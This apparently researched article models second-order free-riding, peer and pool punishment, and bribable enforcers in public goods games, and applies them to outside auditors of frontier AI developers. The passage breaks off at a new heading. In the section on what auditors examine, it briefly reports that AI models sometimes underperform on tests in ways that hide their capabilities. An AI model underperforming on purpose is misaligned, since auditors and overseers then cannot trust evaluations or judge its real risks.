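# Second-order free-riding, bribable auditors and compliance by AI developers

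## The game, the way strategies spread, and what an AI auditor does

A group can often keep its members contributing to a common good by punishing those who don't, but punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. Second-order free-riders contribute but leave the punishing to others, so they get the same benefits without that loss. In evolutionary models, this advantage can be enough to make punishment die out, and contributions with it. One remedy is to pay people to do the enforcing, but they can take bribes from the people they are supposed to catch.

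Researchers built these models to explain cooperation among animals and people, but the same problem now arises in AI. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, increasingly promise, or are legally required, to let outside auditors check their safety work. An honest auditor spends money on a thorough inspection and may lose the client by reporting what it finds, while one that accepts a favour in return for a clean report avoids the expense and keeps the client. When such bribes are profitable, what keeps auditors honest and developers compliant?

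### The public goods game

The usual starting point is the public goods game. Each of $N$ players holds one unit of money and either pays it into a common pot or keeps it. The pot grows by a factor $r$, greater than 1, and the group then splits it equally among all $N$ players, including those who paid nothing. A player who pays is a cooperator ($C$) and a player who keeps the money is a defector ($D$). If $n$ of the *other* players pay, the payoffs, as Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, write them, are

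$$\Pi_C = \frac{r(n+1)}{N} - 1, \qquad \Pi_D = \frac{rn}{N}.$$

Subtract one from the other and $n$ drops out: the defector is always ahead by $1 - r/N$. So whenever $r$ is smaller than $N$, keeping the money pays better, whatever the others do. With five players and $r = 3$ the numbers look like this:

| Other players who pay | Payoff if you pay | Payoff if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
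| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Everyone earns 2 if all five pay and nothing if nobody does, yet each player gains 0.4 by not paying.

(Some papers split the pot differently. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, share each contribution among the other $N-1$ players only, so that contributors get nothing back from their own unit and defection pays at any $r$. With five players and $r = 3$, full cooperation still earns everyone 2, but a lone defector earns 3 instead of 2.4.)

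For AI developers, the contribution is the required safety work, and a defector is a developer that skips it. The pot is the benefits all developers share when the work gets done, such as fewer disasters and public trust in the industry. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example of how one failure can set back a whole industry, including the companies with safer products.

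### How strategies spread

Nobody in these models works out the best strategy by reasoning. Players copy what pays. The simplest description of this is the replicator equation, which Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, write as

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(\pi_i - \langle\pi\rangle).$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of the population using strategy $i$, $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which that share changes, $\pi_i$ is the strategy's payoff, and $\langle\pi\rangle$ is the average payoff across the population. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. The equation includes the factor $x_i$ because nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses.

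In the five-player game above, cooperators always earn 0.4 less than defectors, so the equation for the share $x$ of cooperators becomes $\dot{x} = -0.4\,x(1-x)$. Cooperation declines from any starting point short of 100%. The share of cooperators falls from 99% to 1% in about 23 units of time, where the length of a unit depends on how often players reconsider their strategies.

The replicator equation assumes an infinitely large population. For a finite one, modellers usually simulate the copying itself. They draw two players at random, $i$ and $j$, and let player $i$ switch to $j$'s strategy with probability

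$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(P_j - P_i)}},$$

where $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the two players' payoffs and $s$ is the strength of imitation. At $s = 0$ the choice is a coin toss. As $s$ grows, players respond to smaller and smaller differences. With a payoff gap of 0.4, the worse-off player copies the better-off one 60% of the time at $s = 1$ and 98% of the time at $s = 10$. Mistakes happen too: at $s = 1$ the better-off player copies the worse-off one 40% of the time. Sigmund and colleagues add a small "exploration rate" at which players switch at random, because a population in which everyone does the same thing has nothing left to imitate.

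*Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) shows that if the chance of copying a more successful player rises in proportion to the payoff gap, a very large population follows the replicator equation, apart from a change in the unit of time. The chance of copying in the S-shaped formula above isn't proportional to the gap, so the formula doesn't give exactly that equation. With two strategies and average payoffs, though, it pushes the population in the same direction at a different speed. In a finite population, luck also matters. Traulsen and Hauert derive that a newcomer whose strategy earns exactly as much as everyone else's takes over a population of $M$ players with probability $1/M$. That is only one chance in a hundred in a population of 100, but a takeover becomes likely if enough newcomers arrive.

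The models here describe cultural evolution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains as change in beliefs and norms over time. The word "evolution" is slightly misleading because it suggests biology, where successful types leave more offspring. In these models, auditors see other auditors take bribes and get away with it, and some of them do the same.

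This reading assumes that there are many players, so that it makes sense to talk about shares of a population, that they play repeatedly, and that they can see what others earn. In the simulations by Sigmund and colleagues, individuals interact often and only occasionally reassess their strategy, so they compare averages over many games. Frontier AI fits these assumptions rather badly. Only a few developers are at the frontier, each makes a handful of major releases, and anyone who takes a bribe has good reason to hide it. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) nevertheless applies the same method to AI auditing, with a model population of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies.

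### Peer and pool punishment

Under *peer punishment*, some of the cooperators themselves fine defectors after the game. Each punisher takes $\beta$ from every defector in the group and pays $\gamma$ for each fine. A defector facing $n_P$ punishers therefore loses $\beta n_P$, and a punisher facing $n_D$ defectors loses $\gamma n_D$.

In the earlier five-player game with $r = 3$, let both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ be 0.7, as in the simulations by Sigmund and colleagues. One possible group has three punishers, one defector and one plain cooperator, who contributes but doesn't punish. Four players contribute, so everyone receives 2.4 from the pot.

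- The defector keeps its unit but pays three fines, and ends with 0.3.
- Each punisher has paid 1 into the pot and 0.7 for the fine, and ends with 0.7.
- The plain cooperator has only paid into the pot, and ends with 1.4.

Punishment makes defecting the worst choice here. But a cooperator who doesn't punish earns twice as much as a punisher, and players tend to imitate whoever earns most.

Under *pool punishment*, players pay a fixed fee into a fund before the game, and the fund imposes the fines. Sigmund and colleagues compare this to paying towards a police force, and peer punishment to taking the law into one's own hands. Players owe the fee even if nobody breaks the rules. If all five players in a group contribute, peer punishers have nobody to fine and earn 2 like everyone else, while pool punishers who each paid a fee of 0.7 earn 1.3.

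Paying for enforcement in advance costs more, but it shows who contributes. Without a defector in the group, nobody can tell a peer punisher from a plain cooperator, since neither is fining anyone. With a fund, members who haven't paid for enforcement are as easy to identify as defectors, as Perc (2012) points out in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*.

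An AI auditor has more in common with pool punishment. Someone has to hire it before anyone knows whether there is a violation, and it costs money even if it finds nothing. The match is loose because auditors report violations but leave the penalties to others, and the company under inspection often pays for the audit. The basic pool model also leaves out the people who run the fund, and Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that they did not specify "who guards the guardians". Later models add an *umpire*, a paid enforcer who may be honest or take bribes.

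### What an auditor of a frontier AI developer examines

An auditor here is an outside organisation that uses non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and its conduct against relevant standards. This definition follows Brundage and colleagues, who want audits to cover deliberate misuse, behaviour that the developer didn't intend, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The auditor might test a version of the model without its safeguards, read incident reports and decision logs, interview staff, and trace the use of computing power to look for undisclosed training runs. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an audit takes a few weeks and costs perhaps \$300,000 to \$600,000, and the auditor accepts much of what the company says. The auditor might conclude, for example, that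 three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An audit at the next level takes months, costs \$1 million or more, and relies mainly on evidence that the auditor gathers directly. Only the highest level would rule out serious deception by the company, and in January 2026 they considered that level infeasible. Bova, drawing on a UK government review, distinguishes audits that only check whether a company followed its procedures, as many do, from the more expensive work of testing systems and measuring their effects, which provides direct evidence of risk.

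Customers, journalists and legislators can't judge the claims themselves, partly because they see too little. Companies keep some systems for internal use, and they withhold some details for good reasons, since a full account of how a model might assist a biological attack could itself assist one. Published test results rarely give the exact test conditions or reveal whether the company softened or left out bad findings. Even with the full record, a reader would need considerable expertise to interpret it. Models sometimes underperform on tests, for instance, in ways that hide what they can do. Any conclusion can also go out of date within days or weeks as the company updates its system. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the auditor, and they can't tell an honest favourable report from a bought one.

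### A payoff, a fee and a hope

The word "bribery" covers several kinds of influence over an auditor. The models represent this influence with a single number, $T$, the size of the benefit the auditor gets for a favourable finding. The source of that benefit matters a lot in practice.

The clearest case is an explicit payoff, in which the company gives the auditor money or some other benefit to report that all is well, and both understand the exchange. Corruption in the umpire models usually takes this form. A promise of future work in return for a clean report is also an explicit payoff, even if no money changes hands at the time.

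A contract can openly make the auditor's fee depend on the result. If the auditor earns $F_1$ for a favourable report and $F_0$ for an unfavourable one, then $T = F_1 - F_0$, whatever the parties call it. Such fees are fairly easy to forbid, and Brundage and colleagues say that payment should not depend on audit results.

They add that such a rule isn't sufficient, because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on pleasing the client. Suppose a follow-up contract is worth \$1 million to the auditor, and the auditor puts its chance of getting the contract at 90% after a favourable report and 50% after an unfavourable one. The favourable report is then worth an extra \$400,000 in expectation. This gives the auditor the same incentive as a \$400,000 bribe, though an investigator would find no payment or promise. An AI auditor may also hope for access, since an organisation that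 tests frontier models needs developers to let it see the next one. Individual staff may hope for a job at the company they are inspecting, which is why Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

Under "auditee pays", the audited company pays the auditor a flat fee. Because the auditor receives the same amount whatever it reports, the fee is not in itself a bribe and contributes nothing to $T$. But if the company also chooses its auditor, it decides who gets the next contract, and the auditor knows this while writing the report.

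## Why costly punishment collapses

In the five-player example with three punishers, a plain cooperator earned twice as much as a punisher, because each fine of 0.7 also cost the punisher 0.7. Punishing can cost much less than that, but a lower cost only narrows the gap between punishers and plain cooperators. In the basic model, even a small gap can eventually leave a population with no punishers and no contributors.

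### What each player earns

Suppose a group of $N$ players contains $n_D$ defectors, $n_C$ plain cooperators and $n_P$ punishers. As before, every contribution is 1, the pot grows by a factor $r$, and each punisher pays $\gamma$ to take $\beta$ from each defector. The payoffs are

$$\Pi_D = \frac{r(n_C+n_P)}{N} - \beta n_P,$$

$$\Pi_C = \frac{r(n_C+n_P)}{N} - 1,$$

$$\Pi_P = \frac{r(n_C+n_P)}{N} - 1 - \gamma n_D.$$

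All three receive the same share of the pot, so they differ only in what they lose.

Suppose a group has five players, $r = 3$, and a punisher pays 0.3 to fine a defector 0.7. If one player defects, the other four contribute and everyone receives 2.4 from the pot. The payoffs after punishment depend on how many of the four are punishers.

| Punishers | Plain cooperators | Defector earns | Plain cooperator earns | Punisher earns |
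|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.4 | – | 1.1 |

With three punishers, the defector earns less than anyone else in the group. With one punisher it earns more than anyone else, even after paying the fine. The defector's lead over a plain cooperator is $1 - 0.7\,n_P$, so a single punisher leaves it 0.3 ahead and a second puts it 0.4 behind. It therefore takes at least two punishers to deter a player who compares its earnings with those of the rest of the group. (A player who worked out its own best move would need less persuading. Contributing has a net cost of only 0.4, because 0.6 of the unit comes back from the pot, so one fine of 0.7 would be enough.)

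With one defector, a plain cooperator ends 0.3 ahead of a punisher whenever both types are present. Two punishers can make a single defector regret defecting. With three defectors, however, each of the two punishers pays for three fines and ends with −0.7, while the defectors end with −0.2.

Social scientists noticed this difficulty before evolutionary modellers did. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) proposed remedying free-riding with "selective incentives", which reward people who contribute or penalise people who don't. Somebody has to provide those incentives, and the sociologist Pamela Oliver (1980) pointed out that earlier work had studied the decision to join a collective effort but not the decision to provide the incentives. She also saw that rewards take more resources as more people contribute, whereas punishments take fewer. Toshio Yamagishi (1986) put the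 central idea into the title of an experimental paper, *The provision of a sanctioning system as a public good*. That experiment used a common punishment fund, as Perc notes, so experimenters tested pool punishment before peer punishment. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, list both papers among the studies that tackled what is now called the second-order free-rider problem.

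### How the punishers disappear

Punishers face two separate evolutionary problems. *Punish or perish?* (Sigmund, 2007) sums them up: punishers "cannot invade; and they can be invaded". The second problem destroys cooperation in a population that already has it.

Let $x_D$, $x_C$ and $x_P$ be the shares of defectors, plain cooperators and punishers in a very large population whose members play in random groups of five. Each player has four co-players, so it meets $4x_D$ defectors and $4x_P$ punishers on average. Averaging the payoffs over all possible groups gives two differences:

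$$\pi_C - \pi_D = \beta(N-1)x_P - \left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right) = 2.8\,x_P - 0.4,$$

$$\pi_C - \pi_P = \gamma(N-1)x_D = 1.2\,x_D.$$

The first equation shows that punishment deters defection when punishers make up more than one-seventh of the population, or about 14%, because plain cooperators then earn more than defectors. That is fewer than two punishers per group, because players are now comparing averages across many groups, and a contributor benefits from the 0.6 that comes back from its own unit. Within a single group this advantage disappears, since the defector receives the same 0.6.

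Costly punishment collapses because punishers never do better than plain cooperators. In the second equation, the payoff gap between them depends only on the number of defectors. Both earn the same when there are no defectors, and plain cooperators earn more when there are any.

In a population made up entirely of punishers, nobody defects, so nobody pays for fines and everyone earns 2. A player who stops punishing but keeps contributing, called a plain cooperator, also earns 2. Because the payoffs are equal, imitation favors neither strategy, and the number of plain cooperators rises and falls by chance, which is called neutral drift. In a population of 100, most new plain cooperators soon vanish. But since their expected number stays at one, a single plain cooperator has one chance in 86 of growing into a group of 86, at which point only 14 punishers remain and deterrence fails. With enough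 newcomers, this will happen eventually. Contributions stay at 100% throughout the drift, so nobody sees any warning.

Drift can also go the other way and bring punishers back. When defectors reappear, though, the changes all go in one direction. Putting the second equation into the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_P}{x_C} = -1.2\,x_D.$$

The ratio of punishers to plain cooperators falls whenever defectors are present and otherwise stays the same. Suppose punishers and plain cooperators are equally common and defectors enter at 1% of the population. The punishers drive them out, but their share of the contributors falls from 50% to 49.7%. If their share had started at 20%, it would have fallen by more than a percentage point, because defectors last longer when there are fewer people to punish them. Starting from 50%, punishment survives roughly 65 invasions of this size.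 After that, too few punishers are left to stop the next defectors from taking over.

The figure of 65 assumes that no player takes up punishing at random. Random switching like that in Sigmund and colleagues' simulations would restore some punishers, and could slow or even offset the decline. Whether and how fast punishment collapses therefore depends on how often players switch at random and what they switch to.

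Once defectors take over, both kinds of contributor lose. Plain cooperators survived only because punishers kept defectors away, so the cooperators removed their own protection by saving the cost of punishment. Average earnings fall from 2 to 0.

Getting back is much harder, which is the first of Sigmund's two problems. A lone punisher in a group with four defectors contributes 1, receives 0.6 from the pot, pays 1.2 to fine the defectors, and ends with −1.6. Each defector it fines ends with −0.1, and defectors elsewhere in the population earn 0, so nobody copies the punisher. In a population of only punishers and defectors, punishers spread when they make up more than 40% and die out below that share. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) treats the origin of punishment as a separate puzzle for this reason. Punishers may lose little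 once most people cooperate, but someone has to bear the losses of getting there.

With pool punishment, punishers owe their fee whether or not anyone defects, so a player who contributes without paying it is ahead from the start, and there is no period of neutral drift. With a fee of 0.3 and no fines for players who don't pay it, the share of contributors who fund enforcement falls from 50% to 10% in about seven units of time, even when no one defects. An AI developer that does its own safety work but leaves its rivals to fund outside enforcement for the industry is in the same position. It contributes to the public good and breaks no safety rule, yet it has lower costs than the companies that fund enforcement.

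### Punishing people who don't punish

An obvious response is to fine plain cooperators as well. In a version of the same five-player game, two strict punishers fine both defectors and plain cooperators, and one lenient punisher fines only defectors. The other two players are a plain cooperator and a defector. Each fine still takes 0.7 from the player fined and costs the punisher 0.3.

- The defector pays three fines and ends with 0.3.
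- The plain cooperator pays two fines and ends with 0.
- Each strict punisher imposes two fines and ends with 0.8.
- The lenient punisher imposes one fine and ends with 1.1.

Plain cooperators no longer gain by leaving punishment to others, because strict punishers fine them for it. But lenient punishers now earn the most, because they fine only defectors and leave the strict punishers to fine plain cooperators. If strict punishers start fining lenient ones too, the players who skip that fine will earn the most, so each new layer of punishment needs another to enforce it.

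Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied this problem in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992). Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise one of its results in *Why People Punish Defectors*. If punishers personally gain more from punishing than they lose by it, punishment can spread at first, but only to a modest share of the population, because non-punishers in the same group get the benefit without punishing. Boyd and Richerson also considered players who punish defectors, people who fail to punish defectors, people who fail to punish *those* people, and so on. Such players can sustain cooperation. The title includes "anything else" because the argument doesn't depend on the behaviour being useful. A harmful custom can be just as stable if people lose more by departing from it than by following it, and also lose by failing to punish those who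 depart from it.

Does the chain of punishments have to go on forever? Henrich and Boyd show that each further level can cost much less than the one before. In their model, players first choose whether to contribute and then go through several rounds of punishment. In the first round they can fine defectors, in the second they can fine people who failed to punish in the first, and so on. People who mean to contribute or punish sometimes fail to, with a small probability $e$. If nearly everyone contributes and punishes, then a player who punishes at the last level, $i$, earns less than one who doesn't by about

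$$\gamma\,(Ne)^i.$$

In groups of five with a 2% error rate, $Ne$ is 0.1. If imposing a fine costs 0.3, punishing at the first level costs a player about 0.03 on average, at the second 0.003, and at the third 0.0003. The cost shrinks because punishment at each level requires one more mistake than at the level before. For example, players impose a second-level fine only when one person fails to contribute and another then fails to punish that person.

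The approximation works when errors are rare enough that most groups have none. In groups of 100 with the same 2% error rate, 87% of groups contain at least one accidental defector, and under the model's full formula each extra level reduces the disadvantage by only about 13%. So the disadvantage shrinks quickly with each level in small groups where errors are rare, and slowly in large groups or where offences are common.

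Even in the favourable case, the disadvantage of punishing never reaches zero, so punishment at the last level would still decline very slowly if players copied only the more successful strategies. But a very weak opposing force, such as the tendency to copy the majority that Henrich and Boyd assume, can now be enough to preserve it. Punishment at the last level then puts players who don't punish at the level below at a disadvantage. This usually sustains punishment at each lower level in turn, and finally the original contributions.

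*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson, 2003) builds on the same difference between contributing and punishing. In the example here, a contributor without protection from punishers earns 0.4 less than a defector, however few defectors there are. When 20% of the population defects, a punisher earns 0.24 less than a cooperator who doesn't punish, but the difference is only 0.012 when 1% defects. So punishment is much easier to preserve than unprotected contribution if something has already made defection rare.

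There are good reasons to doubt that real groups solve the problem by adding levels. Henrich and Boyd themselves ask whether anyone really punishes people for failing to punish non-punishers, and write that the infinite version "seems like a mathematical trick". Sigmund reported in 2007 that experiments had failed to find evidence of higher-order punishment. Because players who skip the higher levels are at only a tiny disadvantage, they can also spread by drift. Sasaki and colleagues add that the higher the level, the harder it is to tell these players from those who punish at every level. Someone who fails to punish only at the fifth level behaves exactly like a perfect punisher until one person has failed to contribute and others have failed to punish at each of the first four levels.

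### Experiments in which people punished anyway

If people cared only about their own earnings and expected the same of everyone else, nobody would pay to punish a stranger. Knowing this, defectors would ignore the threat. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested that prediction on 112 students at the University of Zurich.

The students played in anonymous groups of four. In each period a student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so a contributor lost 0.6 on each token while the group gained 0.6. The students played ten periods with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions. Seventy-two of them were "strangers", whom the experimenters shuffled into new groups every period, and the other 40 were "partners",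 who stayed in the same group.

In the periods with punishment, members saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings for that period. One point cost the punisher one token, but the price rose steeply, to 30 tokens for ten points. A student who kept all 20 tokens while the other three contributed everything would earn 44 tokens, compared with 32 for contributing everything too. If each of the others spent one token on a point, the free-rider would be left with 30.8. Three tokens were therefore enough to make free-riding earn less than contributing, provided that all three members were willing to spend one.

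Many were. The table gives the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| | No punishment, all ten periods | No punishment, final period | Punishment, all ten periods | Punishment, final period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, 75% of strangers contributed nothing in the final period, while 82.5% of partners contributed everything when punishment was available. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and fell as soon as the experimenters removed it, which suggests that the threat itself had an effect.

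Students mostly gave punishment points to low contributors, and gave more the further someone fell below the group's average. Partners who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others received 6.8 points on average. Punishment also changed what people did next. Among partners who were punished after contributing less than all their tokens, 89% contributed more in the following period. Among strangers, 78% did, even though their extra tokens went to a different group and not to the people who had paid to punish them.

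At first the groups earned less with punishment than without it, because members paid to impose fines and lost money when they were fined. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth period on, but strangers did so only in the last two periods. By the final period, the gain was about 20% for partners and 10% for strangers.

The strangers might occasionally have met again, though the chance of meeting the same three people in the next period was below 0.05%. *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) ruled out repeat meetings. Students played six rounds without punishment and six with it, and no two were ever in the same group twice. Nobody could profit from reforming a defector, because the defector's later contributions would all go to other people. According to Sigmund's review, contributions fell over the rounds without punishment and rose over the rounds with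 it, although average income was usually lower when punishment was available.

These results are strong evidence that people will sometimes punish at a cost to themselves, but much weaker evidence against the evolutionary argument. Punishment collapses because players see that plain cooperators earn more than punishers and copy the cooperators. In the 2000 experiment, the students couldn't see this. Each student knew their own punishment decisions and the total number of points they had received, but not how much anyone else had punished. The list of contributions also appeared in a new order each period, so nobody could follow another member's record. Students therefore couldn't identify someone who contributed fully but left the punishing to others, so they couldn't copy that behaviour or punish it.

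Ten periods is also too short to reveal a slow decline in punishers. In the calculation above, punishers who start at half the population lose only a fraction of a percentage point per small outbreak, and deterrence fails only after dozens of outbreaks. The experiments measured the effects of whatever willingness to punish the students already had, whereas researchers use the models to study how that willingness could have arisen and whether it would last if people kept copying whoever earned most.

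The experiments cast doubt on the basic model's assumption that a punisher always punishes. Fehr and Gächter suggest that people punish because they hate being the "sucker" who contributes while others free-ride. Chen and colleagues cite later experiments in which people seemed to weigh both emotion and cost when deciding whether to punish. Such people could keep punishing when an income-maximiser would stop, but they might also stop when punishing became expensive.

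The students also punished some people who contributed more than the average. Fehr and Gächter list several possible reasons, based on a questionnaire, including error, a wish to earn more than others, and revenge by free-riders who expected to be punished. This matters for the theory because most models allow only cooperators to punish. Salahshour (2020), in *The evolution of punishing institutions*, points out that when modellers add players who defect and also punish cooperators, these players often invade and undermine cooperation.

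It is also unclear how much of this applies outside the laboratory, where punishers may not be anonymous and their targets can retaliate. In *Reciprocity*, Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments but calls its effectiveness in the field controversial. Guala compared the experimental results with ethnographic accounts of punishment in small societies and with the history of institutions that manage shared resources. Neither supported the claim that people in everyday life sustain cooperation by punishing one another at their own expense.

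## What keeps punishment alive in the models

Communities that share a resource often enforce their rules, many by paying for a common enforcer instead of punishing one another. Sigmund and colleagues take examples from Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), in which the users of mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries finance the enforcement themselves. A common fund doesn't remove the second-order problem, since members can leave the funding to others just as they can leave the punishing. Modellers have proposed several ways to keep enforcement going, each of which needs particular conditions.

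### Fining people who don't fund the enforcers

Suppose four members of a five-player group each contribute 1 and pay a fee of 0.7 into a punishment fund. In the pool model of Sigmund and colleagues, the fine grows with the number of funders, so someone who breaks the rules in this group loses 0.7 for each of the four, or 2.8 in all. (This version of the game splits each contribution among the *other* players only.) The fifth member's earnings depend on whether the fund also fines contributors who haven't paid the fee.

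| Fifth member | Fund fines only defectors | Fund also fines non-funders |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the fee too | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Plain cooperator | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Defector | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the fund fines only defectors, players who cooperate but don't pay the fee do best, and others copy them. Paying the fee becomes the best choice when the fund also fines those who don't pay it.

Players who don't pay for punishment are visible even when nobody defects, so someone who cooperates but doesn't pay loses money immediately, and the slow drift that undermines peer punishment can't begin. The chain of punishments for not punishing also ends here, because a single fee funds the fines on both defectors and non-payers, and nobody can fund the first without the second. This is partly because the modellers chose to leave out any player who would fund only the fines on defectors.

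The drawback is that members owe the fee even when nobody offends, whereas peer punishers pay nothing in that case. Sigmund and colleagues write that "efficiency is traded for stability".

In one version of the model, players could sit the game out, always copied whoever earned more, and very rarely switched strategies at random. Without fines on players who didn't fund the pool, pool punishers dominated only one-seventh of the time in the long run, and plain cooperators, defectors and non-participants shared the rest equally. With the fines, pool punishers took over and stayed dominant.

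Fines on non-funders protect an existing fund but do little to start one. A lone funder in a group with four defectors contributes 1, pays the 0.7 fee, gets nothing back and ends with −1.7. Each defector ends with 0.05, even after its fine. In a large population where everyone has to play, paying the fee earns more than plain cooperation once funders exceed 25%, but it earns more than defection only above about 61%.

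It is also unclear where the rule comes from. Sasaki and colleagues point out that the model assumes players already treat failure to fund as an offence, although nobody had any reason to before the first fund existed. They call this kind of punishment tautological because the system must already exist to justify itself.

### Freedom to stay out

To explain how a few punishers could get started among defectors, *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) lets players opt out of the game. In each round, five players drawn from a population of 100 can either join a public goods game with $r = 3$ or take a fixed income $\sigma$ of 1. That income is more than the 0 a player earns in a group of defectors, but less than the 2 each member of a fully cooperative group earns.

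When defectors are common, players earn more by staying out than by playing, so they leave. Once most have left, the few who still want to play meet in small groups. In this game the pot is split among all participants, including the contributor, so in a group of two a contributor gets back 1.5 from the 1 unit it puts in, and the usual reason for not contributing disappears. A lone volunteer earns 1, like everyone else. If a second volunteer appears by chance, the two earn 2 each whenever they meet, and others copy them.

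These first volunteers may be plain cooperators or punishers. If they are plain cooperators, defectors soon exploit them, players leave again, and the cycle repeats. If they are punishers, defectors can't invade, and the punishers remain until drift replaces them with plain cooperators. Each cycle therefore gives punishers a new chance to take over, and once they do, they stay for a long time. In the calculations by Hauert and colleagues, the population consisted of punishers 72% of the time, plain cooperators 14%, non-participants 9% and defectors 5%. With the same parameters but no option to leave, it consisted of defectors essentially all the time.

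The option has to be attractive enough to draw people away from defectors, but not so attractive that they prefer it to a working group. For peer punishers this means

$$0 < \sigma < r - 1,$$

and for pool punishers, who also pay a fee $G$,

$$0 < \sigma < r - 1 - G.$$

With $r = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, a fund can get started only if the fee is below 1.

Stricter punishment can backfire in this model. When Hauert and colleagues let punishers fine people who stayed out, the punishers' share of the time fell from 72% to 40%, because the first few punishers lose too much by fining so many people. Fines on plain cooperators made little difference under peer punishment, because punishers, plain cooperators and defectors were rarely all present at once.

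The freedom to leave also explains how pool punishment can replace peer punishment, even though a single pool punisher among peer punishers gains nothing from its fee. Peer punishment eventually breaks down by drift, defectors spread, and players leave. Either kind of punishment can then start again. If the fund fines non-funders, pool punishment doesn't break down, so the population eventually settles on it permanently. Without those fines, Sigmund and colleagues' formula implies that in a population of 100, peer punishers dominate about 95% of the time and pool punishers 0.3%.

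Experiments give this some support. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, offered people both systems at once. Most chose pool punishment when it also punished second-order free-riders, although it cost them money even when nobody defected.

Players cannot opt out of some joint projects, and Hauert and colleagues name the preservation of the climate as one. Where players can opt out, the result still depends on their seldom switching strategies at random. In simulations by Sigmund and colleagues without fines on non-funders, a random-switching rate of about 1% was enough to destroy cooperation, and most players ended up staying out. In *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015), Sasaki, Uchida and Chen found that pool punishment rarely emerges in very large populations,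 even when players can leave. They also found that a fund for rewarding contributors could move a population from defection to pool punishment, after which the rewards died out.

Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014) similarly concluded in *Sanctions as honest signals* that pool punishment can evolve only if players are free to stay out, and is stable only if those who don't pay into the punishment fund are fined. They studied an exception, in which payments into the fund act as a signal to other players before the game begins.

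### Punishing by withholding help

In the models so far, punishers have always had to give something up. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) proposes a punishment that saves the punisher money.

Their model has two stages. Members of a group first decide whether to contribute to a common project, at a net cost $K$. They then play a long series of rounds in which one randomly chosen member needs help. Each of the others can help at a cost $c$, which gives the needy member a larger benefit $b$. Another round follows each one with probability $w$. Everybody starts in good standing, and anyone who didn't contribute to the project loses it for life. A contributor who refuses to help someone in good standing also loses it, but recovers it by helping later.

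"Shunners" contribute to the project and help only people in good standing. When a defector needs help, a shunner refuses, keeps $c$ and stays in good standing. A plain cooperator, who helps everyone, gives up $c$ and gets nothing extra for it, so the player who doesn't punish now earns less than the one who does.

Leaving mistakes aside, defectors can't invade a population of shunners if

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{b-c}{1-w} > K.$$

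The left side is what a member in good standing can expect to gain from mutual help over the whole series. In one of the paper's examples, with groups of 100, $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and 20 rounds on average, this gain is 19.8, well above the project's cost of 5. If members accidentally fail to help 5% of the time, it drops to 17.9.

Mistakes make shunning more secure. In ordinary models, punishers have to pay to fine an accidental defection. Here, an accidental failure to help gives shunners a reason to withhold help and keep $c$, while plain cooperators go on paying it. Without mistakes, a population of contributors would have nobody to shun, so shunners and plain cooperators would earn the same.

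The condition doesn't include the benefit of the common project, so a group could use the same threat to enforce a project that leaves its members worse off.

The result depends on the model's assumption that all members know each other's history. Panchanathan and Boyd didn't analyse what happens when members disagree about who did what, because the mathematics became intractable. Tracking records also takes effort, and someone who relies on other people's judgements avoids it, which is a milder form of second-order free-riding.

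*Second-order free-riding problem solved?* (Fowler, 2005) objects that the model leaves out people who accept help but never give it, and shows in a simplified version that cooperation breaks down when they enter. The original rules do penalise these people, who lose their standing the first time they refuse to help a member in good standing. The objection is therefore most serious where a group records contributions but not help.

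Panchanathan and Boyd acknowledge that shunning is also hard to start. Suppose people already help each other but pay no attention to who contributes to the project. When the first shunners refuse to help these neighbours, the neighbours see the refusal as selfishness and stop helping the shunners. The more rounds of help there are, the more the shunners lose. Long-lasting mutual aid therefore protects the shunning rule once it exists but makes it harder to introduce.

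### Neighbours and shared costs

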